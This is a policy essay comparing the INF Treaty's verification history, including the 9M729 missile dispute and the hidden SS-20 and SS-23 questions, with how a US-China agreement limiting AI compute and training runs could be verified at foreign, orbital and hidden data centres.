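| Orbit | One H100 on a satellite that the American company Starcloud launched in November 2025 | Two Google test satellites, due in 2027; up to a million SpaceX satellites, in an application of January 2026 |

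Microsoft's chips in the UAE were equal to about 6,800 H100s. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, a training run on them could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in under two days, so even the foreign compute already running by late 2025 would matter to an agreement with limits that low.

The Abu Dhabi campus would be far larger. OpenAI and its partners expected to open their first 200 megawatts there in 2026. In November 2025 the US government authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips to each of two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. In August 2026, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* still described what the Gulf agreements could do "if realized". Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites five months earlier had given investors a reason to reconsider.

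The Chinese companies mostly rent, and they go abroad in large part for American chips that they cannot buy at home. Under a rule against basing compute abroad, China might therefore lose fewer buildings than the United States would, but more access to good chips.

### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap each country's total computing capacity. An Emirati company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi with 100 megawatts of power for its servers. The site is filled with 56,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s, which the company bought under an American export licence. An American AI company rents the whole site. The UAE has no cap of its own but is willing to cooperate.

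Both the UAE and the United States should declare the site, because they have different information. The UAE can require the owner to report the building, its power supply and the chips' serial numbers. The United States has the export records and can require the American company to report what it rents. Inspectors can start with any discrepancies between the two declarations.

Under the INF model, the United States would answer to China for the accuracy of the declaration, since it made the promise that activity at the site might break. It would have less control than it had at Greenham Common, where it kept possession of its missiles. The Emirati owner runs the building and could keep the chips if the American and Emirati governments fell out. An export licence could partly make up for this by requiring the owner to accept inspections, but this would help little once the chips had arrived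 and the owner no longer wanted American supplies.

Only the UAE can admit China's inspectors, so it would have to promise them entry in advance, with visas ready and a deadline for reaching the site, and bind the owner by law. The tenant's secrets would need the protection discussed earlier. The INF Treaty's nine-hour deadline would be too long for catching a banned training run, because this site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a little over two hours. It would be acceptable for counting chips, which take much longer to remove.

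The hardest question is whose limit the site counts against. Negotiators could choose among several rules:

| Counting rule | Whose limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The UAE's, if it had one | American companies could escape their own cap by renting abroad |
| Owner of the chips | The UAE's, if it had one | A sale to a front company changes the count |
| Country that licensed the chips | The United States' | American chips that Chinese companies rent would count as American |
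| Tenant | The United States' | A new lease can change the count overnight |

The tenant rule fits the purpose of the cap best because it assigns the chips to whoever benefits from them. But if a Chinese company took over the lease, 127,000 H100-equivalents would shift from the American total to the Chinese one without any chips moving, a situation no missile treaty had to deal with.

The parties could require notice of a new lease and keep counting the site's capacity toward the old tenant's total until inspectors confirmed the change or saw the chips switched off. Capacity would count in full even if the tenant left it idle, as an empty launcher did under START I. The tenant rule is harder to apply when a cloud company resells the capacity to customers in other countries.

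The MIRI draft would avoid part of this problem because its limits apply to each training run. A run in Abu Dhabi that exceeded them would be banned no matter who had rented the site. The parties would still have to agree on who was responsible for stopping it.

### A ban or an inspection agreement?

A ban on foreign compute would be simpler, because no third country would have to consent and each government would control every site it had to declare. It would also avoid the risk, raised by Brookings, that a host will use its control over a data centre as leverage in a dispute. Under an inspection treaty, the host could shut the inspectors out and make its tenant's government look as if it were cheating.

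The ban on foreign basing was useful for missiles partly because a missile's nationality is easy to recognise. A satellite photograph of a Soviet ICBM in Cuba would have been close to proof of a violation. A photograph of a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not show who rents it, so analysts would also need contracts and staff records. Anyone who wanted to cheat could put the lease in a local company's name.

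A ban would also be expensive. START I's ban on foreign basing required little change because both countries already kept their ICBMs at home, but American cloud companies have customers and data centres on several continents. Brookings points out that running models near users can improve performance and reduce the cost of sending data, while training depends much less on location.

Bringing all compute home would also increase demand for domestic sites and electricity, both of which are contested. Brookings reports that some American counties have already suspended data-centre construction and that some states are considering doing so.

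A ban on foreign training alone would be less burdensome, but it would need the limits on connections between chips discussed earlier. Somebody would have to inspect those connections in the host country, so even this narrower ban would depend on agreements with host countries.

Those agreements are harder to secure when more host countries are involved. The United States needed five to agree in 1987, and an AI agreement might need dozens. Any of them could refuse or demand something in return.

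A conditional ban seems better than either pure version. Each party would promise to keep large clusters only at home or in countries that had already signed an inspection agreement. This would keep the regulated objects where inspectors can go, which seems to have been the main purpose of Article V(28), without requiring every data centre to move. It would also give possible hosts a reason to sign, since a country that refused would lose American and Chinese tenants. Existing sites would be listed by name and given a transition period. The ban would not prevent fraud over who the tenant is, but inspectors inside the building would be more likely to detect it than satellites would.

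### Ships, the seabed and satellites

An outright ban is easier to justify at sea and in orbit, where companies have built very little, than it is abroad.

Inspectors could still check on an undersea data centre. Between 2018 and 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. Inspectors could count the chips in such a container before the owner sealed and sank it, then check the seals when it came up. If its power comes by cable from a country that admits inspectors, they could also meter the supply or watch somebody switch it off. The conditional ban could cover such a site by treating it as part of the country where the cable comes ashore.

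A ship with its own generators needs no power cable from shore. It can move from one country's waters to another's, and on the high seas it is subject mainly to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, a country its owner can choose. Negotiators could ban large clusters on ships, as START I banned missiles on surface ships. They could count a barge moored in a harbour and powered from shore as a building.

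Satellites are easy to count because governments can detect launches and track objects in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Computing at scale also needs large areas of solar panels. If the panels turn 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity, 100 megawatts takes about 250,000 square metres of them, the area of a square 500 metres on each side. Inspectors could count the chips before launch, and the owner would struggle to add more afterwards.

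Inspectors could not visit the satellites once they were in orbit. To learn what the chips were doing, the other side would have to rely on the owner's data or on monitoring devices built into the satellites. To stop a banned training run, it would need the owner's cooperation or a weapon that could reach orbit. Inspection before launch might be enough for an agreement that only counts chips, but a ban on large orbital clusters would be safer for one that limits training. Such a ban would be much easier to negotiate while the industry consists of a few test satellites than after companies have spent billions of dollars on launching more.

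## The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

In the dispute that ended the INF Treaty in August 2019, the United States accused Russia of using an ordinary test site to develop a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Most of the tests would have looked lawful to anyone who watched them one at a time. Bans on basing weapons abroad, on the seabed or in orbit help when a weapon is found in a forbidden place, but the location of these tests was permitted and unsuspicious.

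### The ban and its exception for tests

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried. It did not limit missiles of the same range launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. This distinction is awkward for cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, because engineers can often adapt one design to launch from either a ship or a truck.

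Designers of naval missiles like to test them on land, where launches cost less and collecting data is simpler. Article VII therefore made an exception, in the text that FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces. A cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if it met all these conditions:

- It was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode".
- The launch took place at a test site.
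- The launcher was fixed to the ground and served only for tests.
- The launcher looked different from those for ground-launched cruise missiles.

Satellites can help check the last three conditions, but the first depends on where the owner intends to deploy the missile, and deployment may be years away.

Article VII also defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover "flying until fuel exhaustion", whether or not it had ever flown that far. A cruise missile can come down after 400 kilometres with most of its fuel unused, so a short flight is weak evidence of its range.

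### The American account

The fullest public version of the American case is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement from 30 November 2018. Coats said that Russia had begun developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, at Novator, a design bureau that was working on several similar cruise missiles. He said Russia had finished testing the missile by 2015.

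According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for short-range army missiles. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected those tests to disguise the violation.

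This argument holds only if the same missile flew in both kinds of test. If Russia had flown a naval missile from the fixed launcher and a different, short-range one from the truck, it would not have violated the treaty. American analysts needed years to rule that out. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of a new cruise missile since 2008 but "did not know until later in the test series" that it was ground-launched.

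Most of the dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), which relies on press reports for several of the early ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Tests begin at Kapustin Yar, a range in southern Russia |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration mentions its concerns to Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
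| January 2014 | They brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets for the first time since 2000 |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the missile as the 9M729, and the commission meets again |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
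| 4 December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers endorse the accusation, and Washington gives Russia 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives formal notice, and both sides suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Two senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet before 2011 to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The Congressional Research Service thought it more likely that a few flights had not given analysts enough data to judge confidently. Gottemoeller's testimony supports this explanation, though she was defending her own government's conduct.

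There was also too little evidence for outsiders to work out which missile the Americans meant. In *Cruise missiles and INF* (2015), Podvig suggested that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a fairly technical violation. Jeffrey Lewis, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2015), agreed that the 9M729 probably looked the same as a naval missile but denied that this made the violation a technicality. The missile had an army designation, and the State Department said it had its own launcher. He pointed out that the treaty had required the United States to destroy the ground-launched version of its naval cruise missile, the Tomahawk.

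### Inspections had already ended

The INF Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years after it took effect, until May 2001. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185. After both sides had destroyed their declared missiles in 1991, inspectors mostly checked that the old bases stayed out of use. When the 9M729 tests began, the United States had been relying on satellites and other intelligence for about seven years.

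Extending the inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729. Inspectors could go only to sites on the treaty's list, which mostly covered missiles that no longer existed. The permanent monitors at Votkinsk had watched a ballistic missile factory, while the 9M729's developer, Novator, designs its cruise missiles in Yekaterinburg.

The treaty also exempted "research and development launch sites" from inspection. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), Podvig concluded that the disputed tests had probably taken place at one of these sites, a launch pad at Kapustin Yar. If so, American inspectors could not have visited the pad even in the 1990s. A right to inspect suspected sites would have given them access, but a team arriving between tests might have found only a fixed launcher of the kind Article VII allowed.

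### Russia's denial

Coats said that for five years Russia denied any wrongdoing, asked for more details so it could learn how the Americans had detected the tests, and accused the United States of violations. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its name. It then claimed that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres.

Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, said at a briefing near Moscow on 23 January 2019 that the 9M729 had a maximum range of 480 kilometres, according to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He said its heavier warhead and guidance system made its range 10 kilometres shorter than that of the 9M728, an older missile that the Americans had not challenged. Workers fuelled the 9M729 at the factory, he said, and soldiers could not add more fuel. He also said that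 none of the surface-to-surface missiles launched from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014 had flown to a range covered by the INF Treaty, apart from strategic missiles, which Russia had reported to the United States.

The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* reports that Russia displayed two launch canisters and a launcher at the briefing, but not the missile itself. The Russian ministry said that the United States, Britain, France, Germany, NATO and the European Union had all declined invitations, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Presses Claim In Cold War Missile-Pact Dispute*. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that "just looking at one missile won't be enough".

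Maas had a point, because a missile on display might not have the same tank or fuel load as one flown from a test pad. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, had already rejected a similar offer in Geneva because an inspection could not confirm how far the missile would fly. Inspectors could have learned a good deal if allowed to measure the tank, fuel and engine, but very little from looking at a closed canister.

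Podvig argued that Matveyevsky's claim about the launches had put the burden back on the United States. If it had tracked a long flight from that test range, it could say that the general was wrong. He saw a possible loophole because the Russian table of launches left out naval missiles, and Russia must have tested its Kalibr naval missile somewhere. He did not expect a direct American answer. The public dispute over a measurable fact, how far a few missiles flew, remained unresolved because the American records were secret and the treaty had created no shared ones.

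Analysts can estimate the range without those records. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these* (2025), the analyst Fabian Hoffmann used Russia's own figures for the missile's length and diameter to calculate that the body had room for about 407 kilograms of fuel. At a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour, the engine would burn about 188 kilograms an hour, which gives a little over two hours of flight and a range of about 1,700 kilometres.

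On these assumptions, the missile would have a range below 500 kilometres only if it carried less than 118 kilograms of fuel, under a third of what would fit. Russia's diagram showed a small tank, the same size as the 9M728's. Fabian Hoffmann found such a small tank implausible, and noted that the 9M728 might also be able to fly more than 500 kilometres. His estimate strongly favours the American account, although it is an estimate of how much fuel the missile could hold, not how much it carried.

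### The launchers in Romania

Russia's main counter-charge was about Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence site in Romania that became operational in May 2016. A second site in Poland was due to open in 2018. Both use a land version of the Mk-41, a launcher that on American warships can fire interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that a Mk-41 on land was a launcher for banned missiles.

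The United States replied that the land version of the launcher shared only some structural parts with the naval one and lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. The Congressional Research Service also thought that the treaty's wording supported the American position, because a launcher violated the treaty only if it was for a ground-launched cruise missile, and nobody had tested the land launchers with one.

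Russia could not see the missing software from outside. Earlier arms control agreements had sometimes required similar systems with different purposes to have visible differences that affected what they could do, but the INF Treaty did not require them in this case. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the United States, even if legally in the right, might take further steps to reassure Russia for political reasons.

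In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the ranges the treaty banned, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and their supporting equipment. They had little reason to treat the two complaints as equal, since they believed Russia had already deployed a banned missile, while Russia was objecting to what the United States might do with a launcher. Still, letting Russians inspect the site in Romania would have been a small concession and would have removed one of Moscow's arguments.

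Russia also charged that the United States had used banned missiles as targets in missile defence tests, and that its armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that the targets did not meet the definition of a missile because they had never carried weapons, and that drones return and can fly again.

### Why the treaty collapsed

The United States and NATO say the treaty ended because Russia cheated and refused to stop. Fabian Hoffmann agrees and considers Russia solely to blame. But the violation does not explain the timing of the American withdrawal. The Obama administration had known about the violation for years and stayed in the treaty. In December 2017 the Trump administration also called for saving the treaty, although Russia had deployed the missile a year earlier. Ten months later Trump announced the withdrawal.

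The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the simpler explanation was John Bolton, who had since become Trump's national security adviser. Trump cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and was building up the kinds of missile that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. An American government that wanted such missiles in Asia would have had a reason to leave even if Russia had complied.

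Russia had made the same complaint about its neighbours much earlier. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* dates the first hint to 2005, when Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised a possible withdrawal with his American counterpart. In 2007 Ivanov told the next US defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China". That year Russia and the United States jointly supported opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. President Putin also threatened to leave the treaty over American plans for missile defence in Europe.

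Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from the treaty with six months' notice. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in to delay an American response while it finished the missile. Coats said more firmly that Russia was trying to keep the United States constrained while building an illegal force itself.

These explanations are compatible. By 2018 neither government valued the treaty as much as it had in 1987, and China's position gave both a reason to want new missiles. The violation made the treaty much harder to defend in Washington and helped the Americans win NATO's support for leaving. A more committed American government would probably have kept negotiating longer, but there is little sign that Russia would have given up the missile.

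The six months' notice also gave the parties little protection. Both suspended their obligations on the day the notice began, so the limits stopped applying in February 2019 rather than in August, when the notice ended.

### The missile after the treaty

Russia then announced a moratorium, under which it would not be the first to deploy INF-range missiles. It ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. In a statement carried by TASS, the Foreign Ministry cited movement towards deploying American-made missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Fabian Hoffmann considers the moratorium worthless from the start, because Russia already had the 9M729 in service. Russia could have replied that the 9M729 had a range of 480 kilometres and so fell outside the moratorium.

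Russia had also proposed a new siting rule. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes a draft agreement of December 2021 that would have barred both countries from deploying these missiles abroad, or in any part of their own territory from which they could hit the other. The rule would have kept American missiles out of Europe but let Russia keep the 9M729 in its western regions, from which it could reach much of Europe but not the United States. The rule also depended on each missile's range, which the two sides had failed to agree on.

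In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia was using the 9M729 in the war. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a second official who counted 23 launches since August and two in 2022. Ukrainian prosecutors later said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October before hitting a house near Lviv, where five people died. According to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025), the Kremlin referred questions to the Defence Ministry. The ministry did not answer Reuters.

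Photographs of the debris followed in early 2026. Some fragments bore the marking 9M729, and Lewis and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought the missile was probably genuine, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Reuters could not confirm where or when the photographs were taken.

A flight of 1,200 kilometres would be two and a half times the range Russia claimed. The 1,200-kilometre figure comes from a country at war with Russia, and the missile may have changed since the disputed tests. But it fits both the American account and the independent estimate, which makes Russia's figure very hard to believe. This evidence became public more than six years after the treaty ended.

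### An undeclared run in a declared data centre

Suppose an AI agreement lets a declared data centre serve customers and do small training runs, but bans large ones. The owner carries out a banned run there and reports it as work for customers. The register is accurate, every chip is in its rack, and satellite photographs show nothing unusual. As at Kapustin Yar, the activity is in a permitted place, so other parties could not object to it under a siting rule.

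The INF exception suggests that this would be harder if a treaty's limits did not depend on intended use. The exception's weakest condition concerned the missile's eventual use, which nobody could observe during a test. An exemption for medical research would have the same weakness. The MIRI draft's limits apply whatever a model is for, so inspectors would not have to judge the owner's plans.

If an owner split a banned run into several permitted ones, as Coats said Russia had divided its tests, the accuser would have to show that the runs had all trained the same model. Saved checkpoints would help, because a model trained from another's checkpoint usually has similar parameters. The owner could try to disguise the similarity, or train a second model from scratch on the first one's answers.

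The 9M729 case also shows how hard it is to use secret evidence. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but published almost nothing about the flights. NATO had its first briefing in January 2014, but in October 2018 its secretary general was still calling a violation only the "most plausible assessment". The allies fully endorsed the American finding two months later. If a government learned of a banned training run from an informant or intercepted messages, it would face the same choice between persuading others and protecting its source.

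Records that the agreement itself produced would be easier to show. For example, both sides could keep sealed copies of a data centre's power readings. A government that suspected a banned run could name the hall and the week, and the two sides could open the readings together. Naming the week might still give the owner a clue about the source, but it would reveal much less than handing over the original evidence. The readings might be too ambiguous to settle the matter, but neither side could deny what they contained.

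American officials concluded that Russia was violating the INF Treaty about five years before it deployed the 9M729 missile. They used that time to hold meetings, share information and threaten a response, but Russia deployed the missile anyway. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, Washington could withhold another treaty that Moscow badly wanted, but it had no such leverage in this case. A banned training run would leave far less time to respond, so negotiators would need to agree on the consequences of a violation beforehand.

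Those consequences could not rely on destroying the model. The Americans demanded that Russia destroy its missiles and launchers, and inspectors could have watched that happen, as they had with the SS-20s. But nobody can show that a government has deleted every copy of a model. A penalty would have to fall on something visible, such as the chips at the site where the run took place, and the owner would probably keep the model.

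The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. By 2008 the INF Treaty had no inspectors, and it had never allowed any at research launch pads. The MIRI draft would put inspectors at data centres and let them see the code before a run began, a kind of access the United States never had to the 9M729. The missile's history is therefore a much stronger warning about an agreement that relies on site lists and satellites than about one with on-site inspectors.

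## Finding sites that were not declared

Visits to listed data centres are good evidence that the owner described those sites correctly, but very poor evidence that the list is complete, because inspectors at one site cannot check whether the owner has another somewhere else.

Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reviews the American government's account of Soviet compliance with the INF Treaty. That account mentions several small inaccuracies at declared sites. Two SS-12 missiles were still at a base in Saryozek after they should have left, and some SS-20s briefly stood outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, which the parties dealt with by redrawing the boundaries. The possibility that some missiles were missing from the list altogether caused much more trouble.

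### How many SS-20s?

American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. Their estimates are still secret, so the figures below come from early 1988 newspaper clippings included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Some of the clippings relied on unnamed officials.

| Source | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
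| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft estimate for all the agencies, 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own service | 1,000 to 1,200 |

The gap seems to have come mostly from the Pentagon's assumption that each launcher in the field had at least one spare missile. That gave 800 to 900 missiles, to which the Pentagon added 200 to 300 in storage. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 missiles and 509 launchers, or about 1.3 missiles per launcher. If each of those launchers had had one spare missile, there would have been 1,018 missiles, and 364 of them would not have been destroyed.

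Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's main opponent, accused the Soviets of concealing between 165 and 300 missiles. Each missile could carry three warheads, so 300 hidden missiles could have carried 900.

Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF talks began, admitted a week after the signing that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile. He said only inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against that, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have such a right on American soil. But he argued that hidden missiles would have little military value, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed. Nitze's standard for effective verification, which Hafemeister quotes, was that the United States should detect any militarily significant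 violation "in time to respond effectively".

This was a good answer for missiles. One newspaper critic of the ban complained that Moscow could aim its permitted SS-25s at the SS-20's targets, so it had little to gain from hiding SS-20s. Moscow also declared more SS-20s than the CIA had originally estimated, which it would hardly have done if it knew of the estimate and meant to cheat. No hidden SS-20s have come to light since, even though many Soviet secrets came out after 1991. The DIA's estimate was probably much too high, but at the time nobody could prove it.

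### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty also banned a smaller missile, the SS-23. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them at the signing and 239 when the treaty entered into force, and in October 1989 it said it had destroyed them all. A few months later, East Germany's new reformist government disclosed that it had some SS-23s.

When Washington asked Moscow about this, Soviet officials said they had sent SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that each country had received 24. These 72 missiles were nearly a quarter of the 311 then known.

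American intelligence had not suspected anything. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, pointed out that a 1988 Pentagon publication had put the Soviet stock at over 75, so a declaration of 200 seemed more than enough. Hyde was the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a critic of the treaty, but a Los Angeles Times news report (1990) also concluded that the missiles might have stayed hidden if the old East European governments had survived. American satellites spotted some of them only after the East Germans had disclosed them.

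Moscow argued that its list was complete. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and before signing, the Soviet Union had given these missiles to countries that were not parties. Soviet officials also claimed that their leaders had not known of the transfers, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990). The US government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. It also found a "probable" violation, because the Soviets had not eliminated the warhead-carrying sections associated with these missiles.

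Part of the problem was that the Americans had never asked. West Germany owned Pershing missiles that it controlled jointly with the United States, and Hafemeister reports that Washington preferred not to discuss such arrangements. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily make the same mistake, since American and Chinese companies both use chips in other countries and both governments may prefer not to discuss this. It would be safer to require each party to list the chips it has transferred or leased to others, including before signing the agreement.

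Some countries kept missiles even after they were found. By 1997 Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed theirs, but Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had a few and were resisting American pressure to give them up. The United States had at least ensured that the parts needed to fit nuclear warheads were destroyed.

So the Americans suspected an omission that probably never happened, and did not suspect that the SS-23s had been left out. Missing 72 short-range SS-23s did little harm, because they were few compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

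### How small a data centre can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI agreement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. As the computation needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because inspectors already know where the declared chips are and only a few companies make new ones.

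Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, all of which becomes heat. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it will usually have cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside it. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers is therefore unusual enough to be worth examining more closely.

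A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 can fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes largely from one project, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are enough to show that small sites are hard to detect, but too few to establish the size at which detection starts to fail.

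A perfect score on the larger sites could also be misleading if there were few of them. If the program had found 30 out of 30, it could still be missing almost one in ten. And if it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, somebody would have to rule out 1,000 false alarms for every million buildings it checked.

All this assumes the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be hard to hide. They say this range is very uncertain, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public research cannot.

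### What a hidden site could do

At half their peak 8-bit speed, as assumed in earlier sections, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of chips and for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
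|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | About 20 kW | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Under the lower limit, the dangerous sites are those with roughly 100 to 1,000 chips. They are too small for satellites to pick out reliably, but they could break the limit in between 12 days and four months. The draft's threshold of 16 chips would make any undeclared site of this size illegal, but it would not help anyone find one.

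Under the higher limit, an owner would need about 100,000 chips for four months, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting a site that large. A higher limit would therefore make an agreement much easier to verify, but it would also permit much more powerful models, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Nitze's defence of the INF Treaty does not apply well to undeclared data centres. The owner of a hidden missile has to wait for a war to use it and meanwhile cannot test it or practise with it in the open, whereas the owner of a hidden data centre can test a model indoors and use it the same day. If inspectors find the building a year later, its 10,000 chips may already have performed more than 300 times the permitted computation, and it would be too late to respond effectively.

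But a single run just over the limit might not be militarily significant either. Models trained with more computation than that were already free to download in 2025, so a government that secretly repeated such a run with the same methods would gain little. The violation would become serious if the site kept running for months, or if its researchers had much better algorithms. One such run is therefore probably less serious than a few hidden missiles, but a hidden site that can keep making runs could be much more serious.

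### Counting chips instead of buildings

One reply is to look for missing chips instead of hidden buildings. In principle the sum is simple:

hidden chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to estimate the world's stock of leading AI chips from outside. Its *AI Chip Owners* uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten give its total as 20.2 million chips. The unit seems to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million of those, roughly a quarter of the world total. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), was just over 15 million, so the newer figure reflects additional chips, wider coverage or both.

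Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. Epoch found that five American companies held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025.

It has located far fewer. Its separate catalogue of large data centres covers roughly 3 million, or about 15 per cent of the total. Knowing that Microsoft owns a chip does not show which building the chip is in. The catalogue includes only sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and its own satellites should do considerably better.

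That leaves about 4.5 million that Epoch could not assign to a specific company. It attributes 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But this limit holds only if no known owner is hiding chips, and a government intending to cheat might well use chips from one of its own well-known companies.

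Estimates of how many chips exist are also too imprecise to expose a hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, known as TPUs, amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.4 million is enough to fill 140 sites of 10,000 each. Records would have to be accurate to within one part in 2,000 to show that 10,000 were missing from a stock of 20.2 million, and to within one part in 20,000 to show that 1,000 were missing.

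Only the manufacturers' records could come close to revealing undeclared sites. They list chips by serial number, and governments could compare them with sales records and the owners' declarations. But buyers may have resold older chips several times, and some will have thrown broken ones away without recording it. A shortfall of a few thousand chips might just be poor bookkeeping, so inspectors would have to investigate before they could accuse anyone.

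New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. If every new chip goes onto the register, the other side needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, a secret stock could not grow and would slowly shrink as chips failed. Hidden SS-20s would have been in much the same position once American monitors were living beside the factory at Votkinsk. Governments that might want an agreement later would benefit from keeping production records now, because every unrecorded chip sold adds to the stock they would have to search for.

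### Power records, informants and challenge inspections

Electricity records can also help find undeclared sites, because a data centre often draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But factories, smelters, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also have a constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. The records could produce a list of places to check for a hidden site drawing 10 megawatts, but a site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of similar customers.

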